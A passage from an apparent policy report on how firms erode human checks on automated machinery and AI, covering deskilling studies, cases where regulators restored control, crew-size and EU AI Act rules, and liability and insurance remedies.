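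Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took more work. Correcting heavy machinery can take a lot of work, since an operator who stops a haul truck may hold up the whole pit and have to explain why.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who watch and step in when something looks wrong, and people who set objectives and review overall results. The recent experiments tested something close to the first role. Firms that automate machinery tend to move people into the other two, where Bainbridge's objections are strongest.

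A less effective supervisor doesn't necessarily make the whole operation less safe. Suppose an old machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and an alert supervisor catches 90 of them, so ten get through. A better machine makes only ten, but its supervisor is out of practice and catches 45%, so five or six get through. People are safer even though the supervisor is half as effective. But the supervisor now stops only four or five errors a year instead of 90. A manager who asks what the post achieves will see a twentieth of the old benefit for the same salary, and will be tempted to cut the post.

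### What happened to colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off at random by examination date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival.

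The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

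The fall in detection rates may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their first three months had been unusually good by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

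The detection rate with AI switched on, 25.3%, is the hardest figure to explain. It was below the 28.4% that the doctors achieved before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, so a loss of skill alone should not have left the assisted rate so low. A change in the patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overestimated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups were already used to having it.

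Three months also seems very little time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, especially as they did almost half of their later examinations without AI. If the fall is real, they may instead have been paying less attention, which they could probably correct faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

A later trial in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

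| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. But the trial is too small to rule out deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that discusses the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial, calls the Polish result an early signal. Given the Norwegian trial, even that description looks slightly too strong.

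### From doctors to machine operators

The doctors in both studies still handled the instrument and made every decision, while the software only marked the screen. A control-room operator at an automated mine no longer drives at all, and would probably lose that skill more completely. But driving skill may matter less there, because a stopped truck is usually safe. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Deskilling is much more dangerous among pilots and power grid operators. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to stay stable until somebody can land it.

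Such a decline would also be much harder to detect in control-room operators. Doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, so a few hundred examinations can reveal a decline. An operator might face a serious fault once in several years. If operators became a fifth less likely to handle one correctly, roughly the size of the Polish decline, no single plant's records would show it.

Workers may notice their skills fading before anyone can measure it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, but one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly and said, "My intuition is rusting." Others feared becoming bystanders in their own practice. The study used interviews and observations rather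 than tests of skill, so it is better evidence of the staff's fears than of any actual loss of skill.

### A firm that gave up its software

Researchers seldom get to see what happens when a firm takes automation away. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes a case at a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, specialised software had calculated depreciation on its clients' buildings, vehicles and equipment, which is complicated because Finnish accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently. In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

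*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes accountants who no longer knew how to do their work after the software that automated it was discontinued. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. The old software had been making an adjustment that the accountants didn't know was needed, and the colleague responsible for keeping up with the rules had left soon after the change. One accountant had never done the work by hand, so she had no old skill to recover.

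At one firm, the accounting software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking it. It could explain its calculations, but they rarely read the explanations. The firm offered training, but managers saw good results and did not insist that people attend. As the accountants lost practice, working by hand became harder, which gave them another reason to rely on the software. The same thing could easily happen to operators in a control room.

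Recovery took about two years. The accountants studied old client records in the retired software, worked out its method from its tax forms, and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory, and the firm paid the software's supplier to sort out the hardest cases. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The evidence comes from one firm and depends heavily on interviews with the few people who had used both systems.

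The firm also had advantages that many operators of machinery would lack. Its old records showed what a correct answer looked like, and the supplier's consultants still knew the work. The accountants could also correct a wrong balance sheet later, whereas the operators of a chemical plant can't safely relearn their job by making mistakes.

### What makes a check hard to restore

How long it takes to rebuild a workforce depends on how many people still know the work. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 operators, each experienced operator can train four people a year, and each trainee can teach others after a year. The workforce then grows fivefold every year. If 50 experienced operators remain, the industry will have enough after two years. If only five remain, it will take four. If none remain, the industry has to start from manuals, old records and whatever the machine's supplier is willing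 to sell.

Human control can be harder to restore when a machine lacks controls than when it only lacks an operator. Tesla designed its Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, without a steering wheel or pedals. If a regulator wanted safety drivers back, Tesla would have to rebuild the cars or use different ones. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic change, in which manufacturers replace switches and levers with touchscreens, partly to cut costs. One example is the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017 after its touchscreen controls confused the crew. The US Navy later decided to return to physical throttles on its destroyers. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, now requires physical controls for some functions for its top rating. Organisations can therefore reverse such decisions, though refitting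 a fleet costs far more than keeping the levers would have. Some lost controls don't need to be restored, such as the speed lever that lift attendants once used.

People working in a service that cannot stop, such as a hospital or a power grid, have little time to relearn anything. Their managers need another way of doing the work before they can give up the current one.

Suppliers and customers may also have adapted to the machine, as those of the automated steel mill did. There is little evidence about how serious this obstacle is, because few businesses outside financial markets trade at machine speed yet. The accounting firm did not face this obstacle, since its clients and the tax agency still worked at human speed.

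Managers can easily overlook these obstacles if they consider one job at a time. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose tracking what they call automation debt. They calculate the share of a process's working time that is automated:

ρ = automated working time / total working time.

A warning appears when ρ reaches 0.80, for example when a bank has automated four of the five equally long steps in approving a loan. The proposal also scores whether staff could still do the work by hand, how long the service could be down and what it would cost to restore human oversight. It has been tried only on stylised examples, and it has a serious gap, because the warning disappears if regulations require a person at any one step, even if that person has lost the skill to do the job. At the Finnish firm, the accountants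 were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check.

### Cases where people regained control

Aviation regulators regained control of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals and had sold the aircraft partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. Pilots were therefore expected to handle a failure that nobody had prepared them for, a situation very close to the one Bainbridge described.

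Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018. They grounded it almost everywhere within three days of the second, in March 2019, although Boeing maintained that it was safe. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act less often and less strongly, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Airlines managed by flying other aircraft and cancelling some flights. The grounding affected fewer than 400 of the world's more than 20,000 airliners, and in 2020 the pandemic left airlines with far more aircraft than they needed.

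California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. Passengers could still take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo. The following spring, months before General Motors closed the business, Cruise returned to the roads in Phoenix with people behind the wheel. It could do this because the cars were adapted from an ordinary model with a steering wheel. Cruise had also been developing a shuttle without a steering wheel, which could not have returned with a human driver.

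In both cases, a regulator had the power to stop the machines, people had another way to travel, and few depended on the service that stopped. The aircraft and the cars also still had manual controls. So did the Yokohama metro's trains, which is why drivers could return after the accident there.

Limited dependence on the machinery may matter most for restoring control. If driverless taxis carry 5% of a city's trips, other transport has to carry about 5% more when a regulator stops them. If they carry 80%, other transport has to carry five times its usual load. The regulator has the same legal power in both cases but would be much more reluctant to use it in the second. These cases of restored control were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

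### What the findings mean for the four views

| Finding | Cost pressure inside a firm is enough | Competition can spread the loss | Lasting loss takes intent | Removing people usually makes machines safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People miss many errors made by reliable machines | Supports it: the check weakens before anyone cuts it, and then looks like a waste of money | Supports it slightly: a firm gives up little by dropping a weak check | Supports it slightly: an opponent can exploit supervisors who have stopped looking | Supports it: removing a weak check costs little safety |
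| Skills can fade unnoticed, though the medical evidence is mixed | Supports it: the accounting firm lost skills without meaning to | Leaves it open: no study here covers a whole industry | Little effect, except that an attack does more harm if nobody can work by hand | Weakens it where a machine cannot safely stop |
| Firms remove manual controls and come to depend on suppliers | Supports it: a small saving now can make a later repair expensive | Supports it if most firms do the same | Weakens it: control can be hard to restore without an opponent | Little effect where automatic safeguards work, as in lifts |
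| People regained control of aircraft, cars and accounts | Weakens the claim that the loss becomes permanent | Leaves it open: substitutes still existed | Supports it: no machine or attacker fought the repair | Supports its claim that mistakes get corrected, but regulators had to force the two biggest corrections |

The recoveries described here barely test the view that competition can spread the loss of human control. That view predicts trouble when the substitutes have disappeared as well, but in every case somebody outside still knew how to do the work, whether pilots, taxi drivers or a software supplier's consultants. No industry has yet had to restore human control after giving it up completely.

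## Governance tools that keep people in place

Restoring a human check is slow and uncertain, so lawmakers have sometimes tried to stop firms from removing it. Such rules cover trains, AI systems, autonomous machinery and driverless cars. Most require a person to be present or the machine to let a person step in, but hardly any require evidence that the person would notice a fault in time.

### Two people on a train

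American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling. In April 2024 the FRA made two the minimum. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), has several exemptions:

- It does not cover some tourist and passenger trains, trains that creep along at up to 10 mph while loading at a mine, or trains under remote control.
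- Smaller railways that had run one-person trains for at least two years before June 2024 can continue, even with dangerous cargo.
- Smaller railways can start new one-person trains by notifying the FRA, unless the trains carry certain types or amounts of hazardous material.
- The largest railways need special approval, as does any railway that wants to start moving such material with one person.

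Smaller railways that use these exemptions must plan for emergencies and lost radio contact. They must also fit an alerter, which brakes the train if the driver stops responding.

To get special approval, a railway must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Its risk assessment has to list every task, including securing the train after it stops, and identify who or what will do it. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic overlooked that task before Lac-Mégantic. An American railway in its position would now need approval, because the train carried 72 cars of crude oil and the company had run one-person trains on the route for less than two years.

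Drift depends on each new practice becoming the standard for judging the next. Under special approval, the standard remains a crew of two, however long a railway has run with one. The railway must report every year on accidents, lost communications and whether its original assumptions still hold. It also needs new approval before any change that could affect safety. The FRA can reopen the case if it sees signs in a report that the operation has become less safe.

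The exemption for established operations is weaker because the FRA considered two years long enough to judge a safety record. Disasters are so rare that two years without one is little evidence of safety.

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule, and in August 2026 the court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted the FRA's reasons for caution and cited an earlier ruling that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent it. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. The FRA also had research on how crews work together and first-hand accounts. One former driver described how his conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to warn a child on the track.

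Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had considered substantially the same evidence in 2019 and decided against a rule, and that its cost-benefit analysis left out the extra wages. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group opposed to the rule, adds in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

Leaving out wages is a fault in the analysis, but better accident data would probably not settle the argument. Suppose a conductor costs $500 a trip and a disaster does $1 billion of harm. The conductor is worth the money if having one prevents at least one disaster in every two million trips. Researchers would need data from many millions of trips to detect an effect that small, so for now the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. For the largest railways, the rule puts that burden on the company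 that wants to cut the crew.

The rule remains in force, but industry groups asked the full court in September to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the systems safely. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that lawmakers kept competence and training duties for high-risk systems when they relaxed a more general duty to teach staff about AI. National authorities can fine a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking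 these obligations. Their enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only in member states that have set up these authorities.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

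Another gap could last much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market by those dates generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A power company could buy a control system in November 2027 and run it for years without Article 14 applying. Halving the staff who watch the system would presumably not count as a design change.

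Article 14 also does not cover most of the machines discussed so far. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Omnibus has moved other machinery to the same approach, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) had complained in *Embodied AI* that the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law was confusing. The Omnibus addresses this, but the EU still has to write the technical obligations for high-risk AI into machinery law. Meanwhile, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the essential health and safety requirements apply in full.

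Those requirements include a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless haul truck. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a remote supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can give these commands only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must not operate when the function is off. A similar requirement might have prevented the near miss in Western Australia, where two trucks drove off as operators were about to board.

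However, the regulation binds the manufacturer, not the mine, and sets no limit on how many trucks one supervisor may watch. A mine could buy trucks that a person can supervise well and then have one person supervise forty of them while doing other work.

### Named people for driverless cars

Since 2021, German law has required a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres when it cannot continue alone. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a car may need somebody on board to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors generally cannot charge for how the car drives itself. A car that needs nobody on board must have a licensed operator, a company responsible for overseeing its journeys. In 2025 the British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half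 of 2027.

California requires companies that test cars without drivers to maintain a communication link between each car and a remote operator. Under rules the state approved in 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline took far longer than that to answer during the San Francisco blackout.

None of these laws limits how many cars one person may cover. They prevent a company from running cars that nobody is responsible for, but the company can still gradually shrink the team.

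| Rule | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 | Step of the drift it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US two-person crew rule | Railways | FRA can penalise breaches and refuse or reopen special approvals | In force; industry seeks a rehearing | Cutting the crew before showing that it is safe |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI, with related duties for users | National authorities can fine | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Leaving supervisors without the means to intervene |
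| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | National authorities can take machines off the market | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Building machines that nobody can stop from a distance |
| German technical supervisor | Keepers of driverless cars | Authorities can withdraw permits | In force | Running cars with nobody responsible |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Developers and licensed operators | Regulators can suspend authorisations and licences | Passed; full scheme planned for 2027 | Running cars with nobody responsible |
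| California's remote operator rules | Companies testing or deploying driverless cars | The motor vehicle department can restrict or suspend permits | In force | Losing contact with cars or leaving emergency calls unanswered |

### Oversight on paper

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can make its decisions worse.

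Green thinks the policies also do harm, because they legitimise systems that officials could not otherwise defend. An agency with doubts about an algorithm can adopt it anyway because a person will review the output. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green would instead require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that people can really oversee it, and then to submit the evidence to public review.

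Green's cases come from government offices, where a wrong decision may cause somebody to lose a welfare payment or their liberty. But a regulator could make the same mistake with machinery. It might distrust a driverless truck but approve it anyway because somebody in a control room will be watching. Experiments on supervisors give Green's argument some support, though their results vary widely.

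In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person working with it who had only limited control over what went wrong. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

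The death in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had switched off the emergency braking, removed her colleague from the car and rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention. A law that names a responsible person could make such outcomes more common, and a company that can pass on the blame has less reason to fix the system. Britain's protection for the user-in-charge is a sensible response, though it doesn't cover everyone who might be blamed, such as a remote assistant.

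Critics also complain that staffing floors protect jobs with no safety benefit, as has happened on American railways. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, yet railways employed firemen on them for decades under union agreements and state laws. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let the companies phase out most of these jobs on freight trains. A rule fixing crews at five in the 1960s would have preserved a lot of unnecessary work. In today's dispute over the second crew member, unions have jobs at stake and railways have wages at stake.

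### What a better rule would demand

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism and still want a person overseeing the machinery. The World Economic Forum article proposes rules requiring overseers to show that they can override the system and to practise regularly without it, as pilots do. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the disagreement is partly about how often a firm could supply that evidence.

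Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that "meaningful human control" requires people to understand how the system makes decisions, have enough time to choose, and be able to intervene in a way that takes effect. They acknowledge that the concept has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write into law. But parts of it are concrete enough for a regulator to use.

Response time is the easiest part to check. A remote assistant who takes ten seconds to answer cannot prevent damage that a fault causes in three seconds, so the regulator should require an automatic safeguard for such faults, as Bainbridge recommended.

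Liu and Xu think a system undermines human control if its design can block people's decisions from taking effect. Waymo's cars do this when they reject advice that conflicts with their sensor data. A regulator could specify which commands a machine must always carry out, such as an order to pull over and stop when it can do so safely. The rule shouldn't cover every instruction, because rejecting wrong advice may save lives. Supervisors also need to know that managers won't punish them for ordering a stop in good faith that turns out to be unnecessary.

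Workload limits would have addressed a known problem at Texas City, where one operator had to run three units. A limit should allow for the busiest hour, not just the average one. For remote assistants, a maximum waiting time during a simulated blackout would be more useful than a cap on cars per person, because better software can reduce ordinary requests without making an emergency easier to handle.

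### How the rules wear away

A rule that binds every railway protects the careful ones, since no rival can undercut them by dropping the conductor. It also gives every railway the same reason to lobby against it. BLET, a union of train drivers, says the large railways' trade association asked the government to drop 80 safety rules, with the two-person crew rule at the top of the list. The FRA is also under pressure from above to cut regulations. Its deputy administrator said it had to remove ten for every new one without compromising safety, and that he wanted more safety inspectors (*Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says*, Progressive Railroading, 2025).

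Exceptions can weaken a rule without repealing it. Two small railways, First Coast and Georgia Central, have applied to run trains with one person aboard while the conductor follows by road. *Serious Concerns Raised as Two Short Lines Petition for One-Person Train Crews*, from SMART-TD, another rail union, objects that the applications do not specify how close the conductor must stay or what happens in heavy traffic, so inspectors could not tell whether a railway was complying. A conductor in a car could still help after a breakdown but could not catch a mistake in the cab. The FRA took comments until 14 May 2026, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026), and the railways cannot start without its approval. CSX, which planned to use the track inspection waiver from July, has also asked for relief from some safety inspection rules.

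Some exceptions are reasonable. When a truck breaks down on an American road, its driver normally has to set out reflective warning triangles, which a driverless truck cannot do. FreightWaves reports that regulators have issued waivers for autonomous trucks. If lights on the truck warn other traffic just as well, requiring triangles would only preserve a job for someone to set them out. Chinese regulators may also have had good reasons to loosen their ratio of remote operators to cars. An exception is dangerous when a regulator grants it because a machine does part of a person's work, and nobody checks who or what will do the rest.

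Firms can also weaken a check while obeying the rule. Before the Montana derailment, a BNSF inspector was doing the inspections the law required, but had too much track to cover and probably missed defects. Accident investigators had repeatedly recommended workload limits, but the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had not set any. The Independent reports that the agency fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from the National Transportation Safety Board between 2015 and 2024, the lowest rate in its department. The FRA says it is acting, or plans to act, on most of the recommendations still open.

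### Testing the check with known faults

Regulators could find out much more by testing whether people catch faults. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A regulator could test the control room of an automated mine in much the same way:

1. Choose faults from past accidents and near misses, including some that set off no alarm.
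2. Work out how long a person would have to prevent harm in each case.
3. Insert the faults at times the staff cannot predict, either in a simulator or on their screens while a second team watches the real trucks.
4. Count a fault as caught only if somebody takes action that would have prevented the harm in time.
5. Count unnecessary stops too, because a supervisor who halts everything will catch every fault.

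Serious faults are too rare to measure a team by, but inserting one test fault a week would give about 50 results a year. Luck can still strongly affect the score on a small test. If a team catches 24 of 30 faults, it scores 80%, but the regulator can be 95% confident only that its true rate is above about 64%. To show a rate above 90% with the same confidence, a team would have to catch 29 in a row. A team with a true rate of 95% would fail that test more than three-quarters of the time, so a fair test of that standard needs more faults and should allow a few misses.

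Firms might still cheat by putting their best people on duty, so the regulator should choose when to test. Staff may also learn to recognise the inserted faults, and no test can include a fault that nobody has imagined. Regular tests would probably make supervisors more alert, which is a benefit, but the score would then hold only while the tests continue.

The result should affect what the firm can claim in its safety case. If the firm assumes that its supervisor catches 90% of a machine's dangerous errors but tests show a catch rate of 45%, more than five times as many errors get through as the firm predicted. The regulator should then give the firm no credit for the supervisor until the check passes the test. In the meantime, the firm would have to improve the check, add an automatic safeguard or show that the machine would be safe enough even if every error got through.

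Giving no credit is deliberately strict, since the supervisor does catch some errors. Partial credit would let a firm keep claiming a weak check as a safeguard even as the check got weaker. But a failed test should not become an excuse to dismiss the supervisor. The firm should be free to remove the post only after showing that the machine is safe enough without it.

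## Governance tools that change what it pays to remove

A law that fixes staffing levels needs a regulator who knows which posts matter. Lawmakers can instead leave that choice to the firm and either make dangerous staffing cuts expensive or require the firm to prove beforehand that a cut is safe. Both approaches suit machinery that changes faster than the rules. But the first works only if the firm bears the cost, and the second only if someone competent checks the proof.

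### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

If a firm cuts a post because other people bear most of the harm, the obvious remedy is to make the firm pay for all the harm. The owner of the hypothetical chemical plant would keep its $400,000 operator post if it expected to pay more than about $267 million of the damage from a $1 billion accident. A court could order the owner to pay the full $1 billion, but the owner may not have the money.

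Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *L* the harm. Society is best off when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes. It may also enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

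Even under full legal liability, a plant owner worth $200 million is still $100,000 a year better off without the operator. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, works slightly better. If courts treat filling the post as proper care, an owner who fills it is not liable, and the break-even point falls from $267 million to $200 million. But the courts would then have to decide which posts proper care requires, which is the same problem a regulator faces in setting staffing levels.

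Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for risk in advance. At a fair price, a $1 billion policy for the plant would cost $500,000 a year with the post filled and $2 million without it. Cutting the post would save $400,000 in wages but add $1.5 million to the premium, so the firm would keep the post.

This works only if the premium depends on whether the post is filled. If the insurer charges the same whether or not it is, the insurance makes the plant more dangerous. An uninsured owner would still have cut only the first post, because cutting the second as well would have added $1.2 million a year to its own expected loss. With full cover at a flat price, the owner would save $400,000 for each post it cut and lose nothing in an accident. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company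 trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance. Firms then have a reason to be careful because their own money is at risk, but the rule also excludes some poorer firms whose work has benefits that would outweigh the danger. He concludes that an asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is.

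Human checks are often hard for insurers to observe. An insurer can confirm from the payroll that somebody holds the post, but not that this person is alert, has time to compare two screens and would dare to stop the plant. Regular tests with deliberately inserted faults would give insurers a better basis for premiums.

### What happened when insurers set the price

The best evidence comes from leaking fuel tanks. In the late 1980s, American regulators required petrol stations and other owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover the leaks, at a price that did not depend on how likely a tank was to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own, so owners there had to buy private insurance.

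Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance, tank leaks there fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. Over eight years, the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks before they leaked. Every owner needed cover under both systems, so the result can't be explained by careful owners choosing private insurance.

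Something similar happened in Texas after a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers, which could already pay, hardly changed. Shavell's theory predicts this difference. Some of the improvement came from firms leaving the industry. The underlying study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

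Both cases concern small firms and hazards that insurers could assess from equipment or past violations. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form. Major accidents at automated plants are much rarer, so an insurer would have few claims to use in estimating how much a human operator reduces losses. It might also refuse to cover a software fault that could affect all its customers at once.

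Fines alone would probably do less. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy. A larger firm can avoid them in much the same way by passing the hazard to a poorer one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) traced hundreds of thousands of American oil and gas wells that changed hands between 1992 and 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and wells that changed hands were less likely to be plugged afterwards. A mining company could similarly hand its oldest driverless trucks to a contractor with few assets. Shavell's remedy is to extend liability to parent companies and others who can control the firm that causes the harm.

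Governments can also set the required sum too low. American states make drillers post a bond, a guarantee that pays for plugging a well if its owner disappears. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared these bonds with the average cost of plugging abandoned wells and found them too small in 11 of 13 states.

### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Makers of defective products, which now include software, must compensate people those products injure, even if nobody was careless. A maker that can still update a machine's software also remains responsible for defects that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves in place.

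The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove that a product was defective. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. They would probably do so for a new driverless truck that lacked the supervisory function EU machinery law will soon require.

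The directive's main weakness against drift is that it covers defective products, not how firms staff them. If a factory buys a sound robot and later dismisses the person who watched it, the robot doesn't become defective. A driverless taxi company that develops its own cars is in a different position, because the law treats a firm that makes a product for its own use as the manufacturer. If a defect and a missing supervisor together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the operator. Makers therefore have some reason to require minimum staffing in their contracts.

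Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used solely for business. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a shop that loses a week's trade because driverless lorries have stopped would get nothing. Makers can also generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

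The directive also doesn't require insurance, so it leaves Shavell's problem unsolved. When a liable company is insolvent, countries may compensate victims from a special fund, preferably without public money. If such a fund charged every manufacturer the same, it would have the same flaw as the old fuel-tank funds.

National governments have been slow to adopt the rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed the necessary law by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) recounts that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A claim against a firm for carelessly using a machine that has no defect therefore still depends mainly on national law. In Britain,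 the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, but the government has not yet decided.

### Proof before removal

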